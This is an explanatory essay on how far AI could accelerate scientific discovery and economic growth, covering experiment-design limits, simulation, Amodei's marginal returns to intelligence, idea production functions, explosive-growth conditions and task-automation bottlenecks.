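A laboratory that checked whole mechanisms one at a time might need 1,023 tests, because ruling out all but one identifies the last. Testing in sequence would take about 256 years at worst and 128 on average. A better design tests one gene at a time by switching it off and seeing whether the disease changes. Each result halves the list of possible mechanisms, so ten tests in sequence leave only one after two and a half years. No test depends on another's result, so with enough equipment the laboratory could run all ten at once and finish in three months.

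Knowledge can reduce the number of tests further. If the literature already rules out all but 16 mechanisms, four tests are enough. If a reasoner is rightly 90% sure of one mechanism, the laboratory can test that one first and do the ten gene tests only if the first test fails to confirm it, for an average of two tests. But at least one test is still needed unless existing evidence already singles out the answer.

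Real tests are also noisy. The table shows what happens if each gene test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

| Approach | Tests | Time in sequence | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check mechanisms one by one, no errors | Up to 1,023 | Up to 256 years | 100% |
| Test each gene, no errors | 10 | 2.5 years | 100% |
| Test each gene, 10% errors | 10 | 2.5 years | 35% |
| Test each gene five times and take the majority, 10% errors | 50 | 12.5 years | 92% |

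A cleverer design could need fewer than 50 tests, but there is a limit. A yes-or-no test with a 10% error rate gives at most this much information:

1 + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits

Identifying the correct mechanism among 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits of information. A yes-or-no test that is wrong 10% of the time provides at most about 0.53 bits, so even a perfect reasoner would need about 19 such tests to be nearly certain. Repeating a test helps only if its errors are independent. If a laboratory grew all its cells from one contaminated batch, it could repeat the test a hundred times and get the same wrong answer.

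Sometimes no available experiment can distinguish between the remaining explanations. Suppose three of the genes sit so close together that researchers can only switch them all off at once. If doing so changes the disease, at least one of the three is involved, but seven combinations are still possible. More thinking about the same results can't determine which combination is right, but it might help someone invent a more precise way to switch off genes.

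The ten tests also depend on the correct mechanism being on the list. If an eleventh gene matters, the laboratory can get an incomplete answer, and nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. Noticing that the list is incomplete is part of what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem of science, and better reasoning might help more with this than with choosing the tests.

### Experiments inside a computer

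Simulation seems to offer an alternative to physical experiments, because a computer can run a simulation at any hour and repeat it easily. A reader of Kelly's essay argued that once enough of reality is in a model, experimenting on the model is a kind of thinking. Kelly accepts that simulations can run faster than nature, but says people still have to check them against real cells and atoms, which takes as long as the real processes take. *Think Twice* agrees that models need physical tests, and adds that scientists can reuse the parts that pass.

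Some simulations are much slower than nature. Programs that simulate the motion of a protein's atoms usually advance about two millionths of a billionth of a second at a time, so simulating one second takes about 500 trillion steps. A computer that runs 10,000 steps a second would need about 1,600 years. Adding computers helps only up to a point, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Approximations can save time, but each one may introduce errors.

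Even a fairly good simulator may save fewer laboratory tests than it appears to. Suppose a simulator examines all 1,024 possible mechanisms overnight and keeps the best 32. Five error-free laboratory tests would then identify the answer, instead of the usual ten. But if the simulator discards the correct mechanism 20% of the time, the laboratory needs a sixth test to confirm its answer, and one time in five it must go back to the discarded mechanisms and run about ten more tests. The average is then about eight tests, a saving of only two.

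Fusion, one of Kelly's examples, shows how this can go wrong. Scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California use lasers to compress fuel until its atoms fuse. They know the basic physics well and have some of the world's largest computers. Simulations led them to expect that by 2012 the fuel would release more energy than the lasers delivered, but it did not do so until 2022. The failed attempts gave them measurements they could use to correct their models.

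### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks both sides go too far. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he starts from an economist's question about what more of one input adds when the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring pilots. Amodei similarly asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence and suggests five things that can limit it.

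| Limit | Example | What intelligence might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Replace animal studies with faster tests on cells |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between theories | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Invent tools that isolate one effect at a time |
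| Constraints from humans | Laws, ethics and people's habits | Improve clinical trials or make them less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

In chaotic systems, the returns to more precise measurement can shrink quickly. If small errors in a forecast grow tenfold every five days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only 15 days. A better forecaster could still choose a different problem, such as predicting the average instead of the exact path.

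Amodei expects these limits to slow progress a lot at first and less over time as AI finds ways around them, although physical laws will always apply. His forecast is about "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and can direct experiments. He predicts it could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". This would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancers and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

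The forecast rests mainly on Amodei's view of how biology progresses. He estimates that more than half of that progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes on small budgets, which suggests to him that skill matters more than resources. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. He therefore thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

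One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which researchers adapted from a bacterial immune system about 25 years after first noticing it. Biologists reported its odd, repeated DNA sequences in 1987 without knowing that they were part of an immune system. In 2005 several groups proposed that function after noticing that CRISPR contained fragments of viral DNA, and experiments confirmed it in 2007. A better reasoner might have shortened the delay by spotting the viral fragments sooner, but only after laboratories had read enough viral and bacterial DNA to make the comparison. The same researchers may also keep succeeding partly because success brings them better laboratories and colleagues.

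Amodei doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. Suppose the longest chain of dependent discoveries in that century has 20 steps, each needing six months of experiments. It would take ten years even if AI did all the thinking instantly and ran every unrelated project at once. With 60 steps, it would take 30 years. Nobody has measured how long these chains are, so his estimate of 5 to 10 years is an informed guess.

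He also expects clinical trials to get shorter, because many are large mainly to detect small benefits. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works five times as well needs about one twenty-fifth as many. This argument is strong for effectiveness but weaker for rare or delayed side effects, which researchers can't see without treating many people or following them for years.

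Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI. By late 2026 AI clearly met part of that definition, since it could prove famous unsolved theorems. But agents still showed poor judgement in open-ended research, so the 5 to 10 years may not have started yet.

### Facts and timescales

Kelly and Amodei disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and Amodei accepts that some experiments have a minimum length. Both could be right, because Kelly's essay is mostly about the day after a superhuman AI appears, when he expects "not much" to happen, while Amodei is writing about the following decade. But Kelly also tells readers not to worry about a transformation in their lifetimes, and his argument doesn't support this, because slow experiments could rule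 out a transformation in a week and still allow one in 20 years.

They do disagree about some open factual questions, including how many discoveries existing evidence already supports, how many experiments have to be done in sequence, and how accurately simulations can replace experiments. The answer to the first varies by field. Co-Scientist's successes suggest that published papers in some fields still contain useful connections, but in others, such as animal research on stroke, the papers can be unreliable. Success in one field is therefore weak evidence of success in another.

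These disagreements matter most for ageing. Kelly expects a cure to take many generations of experiments on living organisms. Laboratory mice live for about two and a half years, so researchers can run only four full-lifetime studies in a row in a decade. Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which trials could measure instead of lifespan. With such a marker, AI might help develop a treatment within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years, but confirming that treated people live to 150 would still take many decades.

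## How economists model the production of ideas

Kelly and Amodei disagree about how quickly machines could make particular discoveries. Economists ask how faster discovery would affect a whole economy, and whether each advance could pay for enough machines to bring the next one sooner. They use growth models, small sets of equations that leave out almost everything about how research works but let them calculate under what conditions progress would speed up, hold steady or fade.

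### Machines that make goods

It helps to start with an economy that automates its factories but not its research. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but require more machinery. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, present a simple version of his model with a fixed set of tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, and machines do it after that. Output is then

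Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. The exponent α (alpha) is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance.

If technology stands still, output eventually stops growing. People save part of what they produce and spend it on machines, but each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, until all their savings go to replacing worn-out machines. Automating more tasks makes extra machines more useful, so output reaches a higher level before it stops growing.

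If technology instead improves at a steady rate g, output per person grows at g/(1−α) in the long run, where α is the share of tasks that machines do. This is faster than g because better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. With g at 1%, growth is 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 2% when they do half. Automating more tasks therefore raises growth to a new steady rate. The growth rate would keep rising only if machines did every task and technology kept improving.

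This simple version doesn't fit history well. Automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution, but growth in the United States and the share of income going to owners of capital were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One possible reason is that people found new tasks as quickly as machines took over old ones. Another is that the tasks left to people stayed essential and expensive.

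The model also doesn't explain why technology improves. To study what happens when machines invent things, economists need an equation for A itself.

### The idea production function

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model starts from the fact that ideas are non-rival. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains why this matters for growth. A company can double its output by building a second identical factory and hiring the same number of workers again, without inventing anything. If it also improves the design of its product, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. (Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones, who described the burden of knowledge, wrote the 2019 paper with Philippe Aghion.)

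In Romer's model, a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant rate, and twice as many would double that rate. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had grown enormously while growth had not sped up. He proposed a more general equation, now often called the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by TFP, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year.
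- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers adjusted for their ability.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts research effort into progress.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, it adds only 41%, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures diminishing returns to research, or how fast further progress gets harder as technology advances.

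Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

Growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Romer's model is the case where β is 0 and λ is 1. If β is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same absolute amount to technology every year, so the annual percentage gain halves each time technology doubles. If β is 3, the percentage gain falls to an eighth of its previous level with each doubling.

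### Growth with human researchers

If people do all the research, technology can grow steadily only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose researchers increase at a rate n. Then R^λ grows at λn, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. These have to be equal for growth to stay constant, so

Long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

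With λ at 1, β at 3 and the number of researchers rising by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year.

A one-off improvement in research doesn't change this long-run rate. Suppose a new AI tool makes every researcher in that economy twice as productive. Technology at first grows by 2% a year, but faster progress means that new ideas become harder to find sooner. By Charles Jones's formula, half of the extra growth disappears in about 14 years. Growth eventually returns to 1%, with technology 26% better than it would have been without the tool.

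The number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. Charles Jones estimates that population growth accounts for about 20% of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, better use of workers and capital, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can increase without limit. If the number of researchers in the example started falling by 1% a year, technology would never improve by more than about 59% from that point.

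### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether β is above zero by comparing research effort with the progress it produced. Their best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35% a year from the early 1970s, doubling about every two years, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers.

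An 18-fold increase in research effort over about four decades is about 7% a year. When growth is steady, β equals λ times the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. Chip density grew 35% a year, so if λ is 1, β for chips is 7% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. Each doubling of chip density then takes about 15% more research than the one before.

The difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much faster in the economy as a whole. Research effort in the United States has grown roughly twentyfold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed level or fallen. Again assuming that λ is 1, Charles Jones puts β at about 3, which means that each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research as the last. The estimates of β for corn and soybeans are around 6 or 7.

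The assumption about λ matters because these data determine only the ratio λ/β, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. If λ is 0.5, the same figures imply that β for the economy is about 1.5. A ratio of one-third could mean that ideas quickly become harder to find, or that this happens more slowly and extra researchers also add less.

Growth may instead have stayed steady despite more research because larger populations develop more kinds of products, which leaves about the same number of researchers working on each. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, accepts that the data on individual products don't rule this out, because companies may drop a product once it becomes hard to improve and start on a new one. Red tape could also have made researchers less productive. Trammell still thinks ideas getting harder to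 find explains most of the slowdown in progress per unit of research effort, which seems reasonable because many industries show the same pattern.

### Machines that do research

The number of human researchers depends on how many children people have and how many of those children become scientists. Machine researchers are different because an economy can build more of them as it gets richer. Suppose machines do all the research and their number rises with technology as A^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how strongly better technology increases the number of machines. Putting A^κ in place of R gives

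Growth rate of A = constant × A^(λκ−β)

The result depends on whether λκ is larger than β:

- If λκ is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than the economy can add research capacity, and growth slows.
- If they are equal, technology grows at a constant rate.
- If λκ is larger, every advance makes the next one come sooner. Growth is explosive, which means that the equations reach infinity at a finite date.

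The time until that date is 1 divided by the product of (λκ−β) and the starting growth rate. If λκ−β is 0.5 and technology starts out growing by 2% a year, the equations have it reaching infinity after 100 years. Growth would be 4% after 50 years, 20% after 90 and 200% after 99. Growth would look fairly ordinary for decades, and then something missing from the equations would have to stop it from becoming infinite.

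κ rises with the share of ordinary production that machines do. Trammell and Korinek begin with an economy where people still make all the goods. Doubling the level of technology then doubles output, so the economy can build twice as many machine researchers, and κ is 1. If machines also do a share α of production, κ is 1/(1−α). With α at its traditional value of about a third, κ is 1.5.

Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy falls far short of the condition for explosive growth. With λ at 1 and β at 3, λκ is only 1 or 1.5. Chip research alone would easily meet the condition, but chips are only one input to the rest of technology.

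Automating research could still have large effects without making growth explosive. In Trammell and Korinek's calculation for κ = 1, long-run growth rises from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate. The number of researchers could also jump at the start. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have supported about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software had been as capable and efficient as the human brain. The computing power of those chips had been doubling every ten months.

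A jump like this could matter more to people alive today than the long-run rate. If λ/β is one-third, a thousandfold increase in research effort eventually improves technology tenfold, even without counting the extra machines that better technology would make affordable. At 1% growth a year, a tenfold improvement takes about 230 years. The gain from the jump wouldn't necessarily arrive quickly, because its speed depends on the values of λ and β, not only on their ratio.

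### Clancy's staircase

The economist Matt Clancy explains explosive growth without equations in New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?*. He pictures technology as a staircase. Each step gives civilisation ten times as much energy to use as the one before, but takes twice as many years of inventors' work to reach. If the human population doubles every century, the number of inventors doubles too, and civilisation climbs one step per century.

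Suppose robots do all the inventing, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many of them. Each step then takes a fifth as long as the one before, because it requires twice the work but has ten times the workforce. The table shows the length of successive steps, starting with one that takes a century, for this case and for economies that add robots more slowly.

| Robots after each step | Work for the next step | Years taken by successive steps |
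|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | Twice as much | 100, 20, 4, 0.8 |
| 4 times as many | Twice as much | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 |
| Twice as many | Twice as much | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 1.5 times as many | Twice as much | 100, 133, 178, 237 |

If there are ten times as many robots after each step, the steps after the initial century take 20 years, 4 years, 0.8 years and so on, which add up to no more than 25 years. An unlimited number of steps would fit into a limited time, which is what it means for growth to reach infinity at a finite date. If there are only four times as many robots after each step, the later steps take 100 years in total, so growth is still explosive.

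If the number of robots rises by only half with each step, each step takes a third longer than the last, even though robots do all the inventing. The steps never end, but civilisation's growth rate falls towards zero.

Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy implies an even steeper slowdown. If β is 3 and κ is 1.5, doubling the level of technology multiplies the number of machines by about 2.8, but the next doubling takes eight times as much research, so each doubling takes about 2.8 times as long as the one before. If one doubling took 100 years, the next two would take about 280 and 800 years.

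### What full automation proves

Aghion and colleagues prove that growth can be explosive even if people still make all the goods. In their example, machines do every research task, λ is 1, and society invests a fixed share of its output in more machines. Leaving out wear and tear, and choosing convenient units, the growth rates are

Growth rate of A = K · A^(−β)

Growth rate of K = A/K

Multiplying the two rates together cancels K and leaves A^(1−β). Technology must eventually grow faster than the stock of machines. If they grew at the same rate, A/K would stay constant and so would the growth rate of K, but the growth rate of A would keep rising when β is below 1. The square of technology's growth rate is therefore larger than the product of the two rates, so

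Growth rate of A > A^((1−β)/2)

If β is below 1, the right-hand side rises fast enough as technology improves for technology to reach infinity in finite time. This agrees with the general test, since λ and κ are both 1 in this example.

The proof relies on machines doing every research task. If people keep even a few essential tasks, these can hold back the whole process. But Aghion and colleagues show that explosive growth is possible without full automation if machines' work can substitute closely enough for people's slower work. Trammell found and corrected an error in the printed proof of that result. According to a note on Charles Jones's copy of the paper, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro has since supplied an "elegant proof".

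The result depends just as much on non-rivalry. When a machine discovers a better way to make machines, every factory that uses the method improves, so machines and ideas together have increasing returns. For the result to hold, society also has to keep investing in machines as it gets richer.

Finally, β has to stay below 1 however far technology advances, and there must be no best possible technology. Charles Jones argues that if there were one, machines would discover everything useful in a finite time, and the economy could then grow only by building more of what people already knew how to build.

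### Physical limits

Infinite output is impossible, and some limits would apply long before output reached that point. In the fastest version of Clancy's staircase, a civilisation goes from using all the sunlight that reaches its planet to using the energy of an entire galaxy in less than three months. Light takes tens of thousands of years to cross a galaxy, so the civilisation couldn't reach most of the galaxy's stars in that time.

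Limits on particular technologies may matter sooner. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, which have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, with power stations, whose efficiency has improved only modestly. The laws of thermodynamics limit how much of a fuel's heat a power station can turn into electricity. If an essential process can't improve much, it will limit output however much other processes improve.

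The usual reply to concerns about physical limits is that the economy is still far from most of them. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, and natural resources account for less than 5% of the economy. Energy use would take more than 400 years to rise 5,000-fold if it grew 2% a year, but only about 12 years if it doubled every year. So growth could accelerate a lot before reaching physical limits, but the faster growth might not last long.

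### Estimates based on human research

Every estimate of β comes from research that people directed, and machines may face different limits. Ideas get harder for people to find partly because of the burden of knowledge, which may hardly affect machines. Machines may also be able to consider larger combinations of ideas.

The growing number of researchers may have distorted the estimates too. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as more people went into research. Adjusting for this raises λ/β from about one-third to three-fifths. AI developers could avoid this decline in ability by running many copies of their best model. But growth becomes explosive only if λ/β is above 1/κ, which is two-thirds when machines do a third of production. The adjusted estimate is just below that threshold, so a small error could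 change the conclusion about whether growth would be explosive.

Other causes of diminishing returns would affect machines as much as people. If researchers have already found most of the easy ideas, AI might, as Aghion and colleagues put it, help the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". Machines could even face a higher β than people if they quickly use up the ideas that need only reading and calculation, leaving those that need slow experiments. There is no good reason to assume that β is exactly the same for machines as for people, but it isn't clear whether it would be higher or lower.

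### Duplicated research

If copies of one model keep producing the same ideas, λ will be low, which could have a large effect on growth. For example, if β is 0.8 and κ is 1.5, growth is explosive when λ is 1 but fades when λ is 0.5.

Trammell and Korinek reply that machines might work together better than people do. Human researchers share knowledge through speech and writing, which are slow, whereas extra computing power could go into one larger system whose parts exchange information quickly. λ might then be higher for machines than for people. This is plausible for reasoning and programming, but better communication seems less likely to help when many systems are waiting for the same year-long drug trial.

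In the extreme case, technology has a maximum rate of progress, no matter how much research is done. Trammell finds this believable because probably no team, however large or brilliant, could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. Automating research would then let technology improve at the maximum rate, but adding more machines would not speed it up further. Better technology might raise the maximum, for example by making experiments faster, but nobody knows by how much.

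Companies might also have too little reason to pay for such fast research. If machines improved on each invention almost immediately, the inventor's monopoly would end before it covered the cost of the research. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which AI speeds up one stage of invention but people still have to do another, and growth slows because the human work is no longer profitable. Governments and charities already fund much basic research and could fund this work too, but they would have to fund far more than they do now.

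## What happens when only some research tasks are automated

Machines will probably take over some research tasks years before others. A laboratory might get its data analysis almost for free but still have to wait for mice to age. Its gain depends on how well extra analysis can make up for missing experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

### Two tasks that need each other

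If analysis becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, the laboratory raises its ratio of analysis to experiments by σ%. When σ is 2, for example, it does 2% more analysis per experiment. When σ is 0, the ratio stays the same because the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions.

Growth models often combine tasks with a formula like this one:

Output = (½ · analysis^θ + ½ · experiments^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = 1 − 1/σ

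In the table, the laboratory starts with one unit of each task and an output of 1, then does more analysis but no more experiments.

| σ | θ | Output with 10 times the analysis | With 100 times | With unlimited analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, both tasks are essential. A laboratory that runs no experiments produces nothing, and if the number of experiments is fixed, even unlimited analysis can raise output only so far. At a σ of 0.5, increasing analysis from 10 to 100 times its initial level adds only about 9% to output.

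### Benjamin Jones's ceiling

Benjamin Jones applies the same formula to a whole range of research tasks. Three numbers determine how much machines speed up progress:

- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do.
- M is how productive machines are at those tasks, on average.
- θ (theta) is the strength of bottlenecks, with σ = 1/(1−θ). A more negative θ means stronger bottlenecks.

"Machines" here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget uses a machine for a task only if it gets more work per dollar from the machine than from a person. It then divides its budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The result is

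Progress = constant × budget ÷ [γ · m^(1−σ) + (1−γ) · h^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

where m is the cost of a unit of work by machine and h is the cost of the same work by a person. Better machines have a higher M and therefore a lower m.

A small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending. Wages make up about two-thirds of that spending in official American and OECD figures, which leaves at most a third for machines. Making machines 3% more productive would then speed up progress by at most about 1%. The effect of better AI is smaller, because the other third also pays for buildings and materials. When σ is below 1, the effect also shrinks as machines improve, because machine work gets cheaper and takes up less of the budget.

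The formula also gives a ceiling. If machines become unlimited in ability, m falls to zero and only the tasks left to people cost anything. Compared with research by people alone, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1−γ)^((1−θ)/θ)

| Share of tasks machines do (γ) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
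| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

If machine work can't substitute for human work, the whole gain comes from moving money to the tasks people still do. When machines do half the tasks for free, the laboratory can spend twice as much on each of the others, which doubles progress. At a σ of 0.5, abundant machine work also makes up for some of the scarce human work, which doubles progress again.

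Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) complain in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that people who cite bottlenecks rarely say how much acceleration the bottlenecks would still allow. The amount matters because a hundredfold acceleration would transform any field, even if people still did a tenth of the tasks.

In his examples, Benjamin Jones compares future research with today's, which already uses machines. He assumes that θ is −1 and that machines account for a third of current spending. If machines had unlimited ability at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, with telescopes and other equipment doing the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. If AI had unlimited ability at all of those tasks and also took over a quarter of people's tasks, progress could be four times as fast. If it took over 90% of people's tasks, progress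 could be 225 times as fast.

He also works out what a tenfold acceleration would require, assuming that machines now do half of all tasks. However capable AI was, it would have to take over about half of the tasks people still do. If it took over 60% of them, machines would need to be roughly 100 times as productive as they are today. If it took over 80%, they would need to be ten times as productive. Extending AI to more tasks is therefore more valuable than making it much better at a few, which weakens the case that very capable AI could transform laboratory science by reasoning alone.

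The ceilings assume the laboratory can use the money it saves to speed up the remaining tasks. It can hire more interviewers if the remaining task is interviewing patients, but it can't shorten a year-long wait to see whether they recover. If no amount of money speeds up the last 10% of tasks, the ceiling at a σ of 0.5 falls from 100 times to 10 times, and with no substitution between tasks, research doesn't speed up at all.

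All these figures also describe the initial jump in speed. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, some of the gain later disappears.

### Steady automation without acceleration

In practice, machines take over tasks gradually. In New Things Under the Sun, Clancy uses his staircase example again to show how this affects growth. As before, each step takes twice as much work as the last, and the number of human inventors grows by 0.7% a year. But now invention consists of many tasks, all of them essential, and each year machines take over 2.3% of the tasks that people still do.

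Inventors whose tasks are automated move to the remaining ones. The number of people working on each remaining task therefore grows by about 3% a year, with 2.3% from automation and 0.7% from population growth. It doubles every 23 years, which is just enough to do twice as much work, so civilisation climbs one step every 23 years instead of one a century without automation.

The pace never increases. After a century, people do only a tenth of the original tasks, so there are ten times as many inventors per task, and population growth doubles that to 20 times. But civilisation has climbed about 4.3 steps by then, and the next step takes about 20 times as much work as the first. Going from 90% to 99% automation would multiply the number of inventors per task by ten again, but that would take another century at this rate.

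Growth in this example depends on how fast machines take over tasks, not on how many they already do. If they took over 5.3% of the remaining tasks each year, a step would take about 12 years. For growth to keep accelerating, the rate of automation would have to keep rising, or machines would have to take over every task. Clancy assumes a constant rate for simplicity, so his example can't show whether automation would continue at a constant rate in a real economy.

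### Automation since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American history to estimate how automation affects growth. They treat the economy as a set of essential tasks, each of which people or machines can do, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3.

To find out when machines took over each task, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. It first listed at least 100 important tasks in each sector, such as fitting windscreens in car manufacturing. Each task had to be one that people could in principle do and that already existed in the mid-twentieth century. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines did at ten-year intervals. For American private business as a whole, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining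 tasks each year, close to the figure in Clancy's example.

A firm typically switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. In the March 2026 draft, the numbers for private business are

TFP growth of 1.2% a year ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The −0.1% is the contribution of people getting better at their tasks, plus everything else that affects productivity. The 0.35 is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and 3.6% is how much faster machines improved than people.

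Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but that machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Farms would have had better tractors, for example, but offices would still have employed people to do sums. At least 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. With σ below 1, machines that keep improving at a fixed set of tasks take a shrinking share of spending, so each further improvement adds less to output.

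The 87% estimate is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put the loss at "essentially all" TFP growth, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. In the March draft, lowering σ to 0.1 cuts the loss to 57%. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their advantage over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, but the draft gives no figure for the lost growth in that case.

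Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", which is fair because it depends on a chatbot's judgement of how much of a task machines did in, say, 1957. The general claim that growth depends on machines spreading to new tasks is more believable than any particular percentage.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research and so leads to more ideas. They assume that research gets harder as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy, with β at 3.

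They run the model with two sets of numbers. One continues the trend in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where they gained 9.5 percentage points a year on people. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from May, gives newer results than the March draft:

- If past trends continue, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 3% only late in this century. People are then 38% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.
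- If all machines improve as computers have, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The March draft had put it just below 10%.

Long-run growth depends on whether some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth becomes explosive. If past trends continue, these two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. If the model instead uses the computer industry's numbers, the difference appears much sooner, because income in the March draft becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

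The slower future is closer to explosive growth than it appears. In the March draft, growth roughly meets the condition for an explosion if

(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3% is greater than 1

The 0.5% is people's rate of improvement, 1.43 is 1/(1−σ), and 3% is the economy's current growth rate, including population growth. An automation rate of 1.7% gives 0.98, and a rate of 1.8% would give 1.02. ChatGPT's estimates could easily be wrong by that much. But such an error would make little difference for decades, because growth that only just meets the condition accelerates very slowly.

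These simulations provide little evidence about what would happen if AI automated research before other work. In the model, producing goods and producing ideas require the same mix of tasks, so machines take over both at the same pace.

Another of Jones and Tonetti's calculations can also mislead. They find that output would rise by less than 20% if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they value at a third of the economy. But this holds the amount of other work constant, as if the office workers whom machines replaced did no other work. If those workers and their equipment moved to other tasks and were equally productive there, the same formula gives a rise of nearly 80%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

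### Is σ below 1 in research?

Jones and Tonetti base their σ on the whole economy. Most studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines estimate an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. The share of American business income that goes to computers also fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers became far more powerful and firms used them everywhere. This fits a σ below 1, because total spending on an input then falls when its price falls.

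There is less evidence on research itself. Benjamin Jones relies mainly on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ below zero in all of them, and about −1 in the typical field, which means a σ of 0.5. But the study measured how team members' abilities combine, so its estimates may overstate or understate how much slow experiments limit the gains from fast computers.

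There is some historical evidence that speeding up one research task speeds up research as a whole by much less. Benjamin Jones says a matrix calculation that takes his computer a minute would take him his whole life by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up by anything close to that much. One reason, according to Charles Jones, is that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Similarly, much faster chemistry in drug research did not lead to more drugs per dollar.

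But if ideas were getting harder to find at the same time, better tools may have prevented a much steeper slowdown. A low σ and a high β can produce the same record in a single field. In most laboratory sciences σ is probably below 1, but nobody knows its value precisely enough to choose between the columns of the ceiling table.

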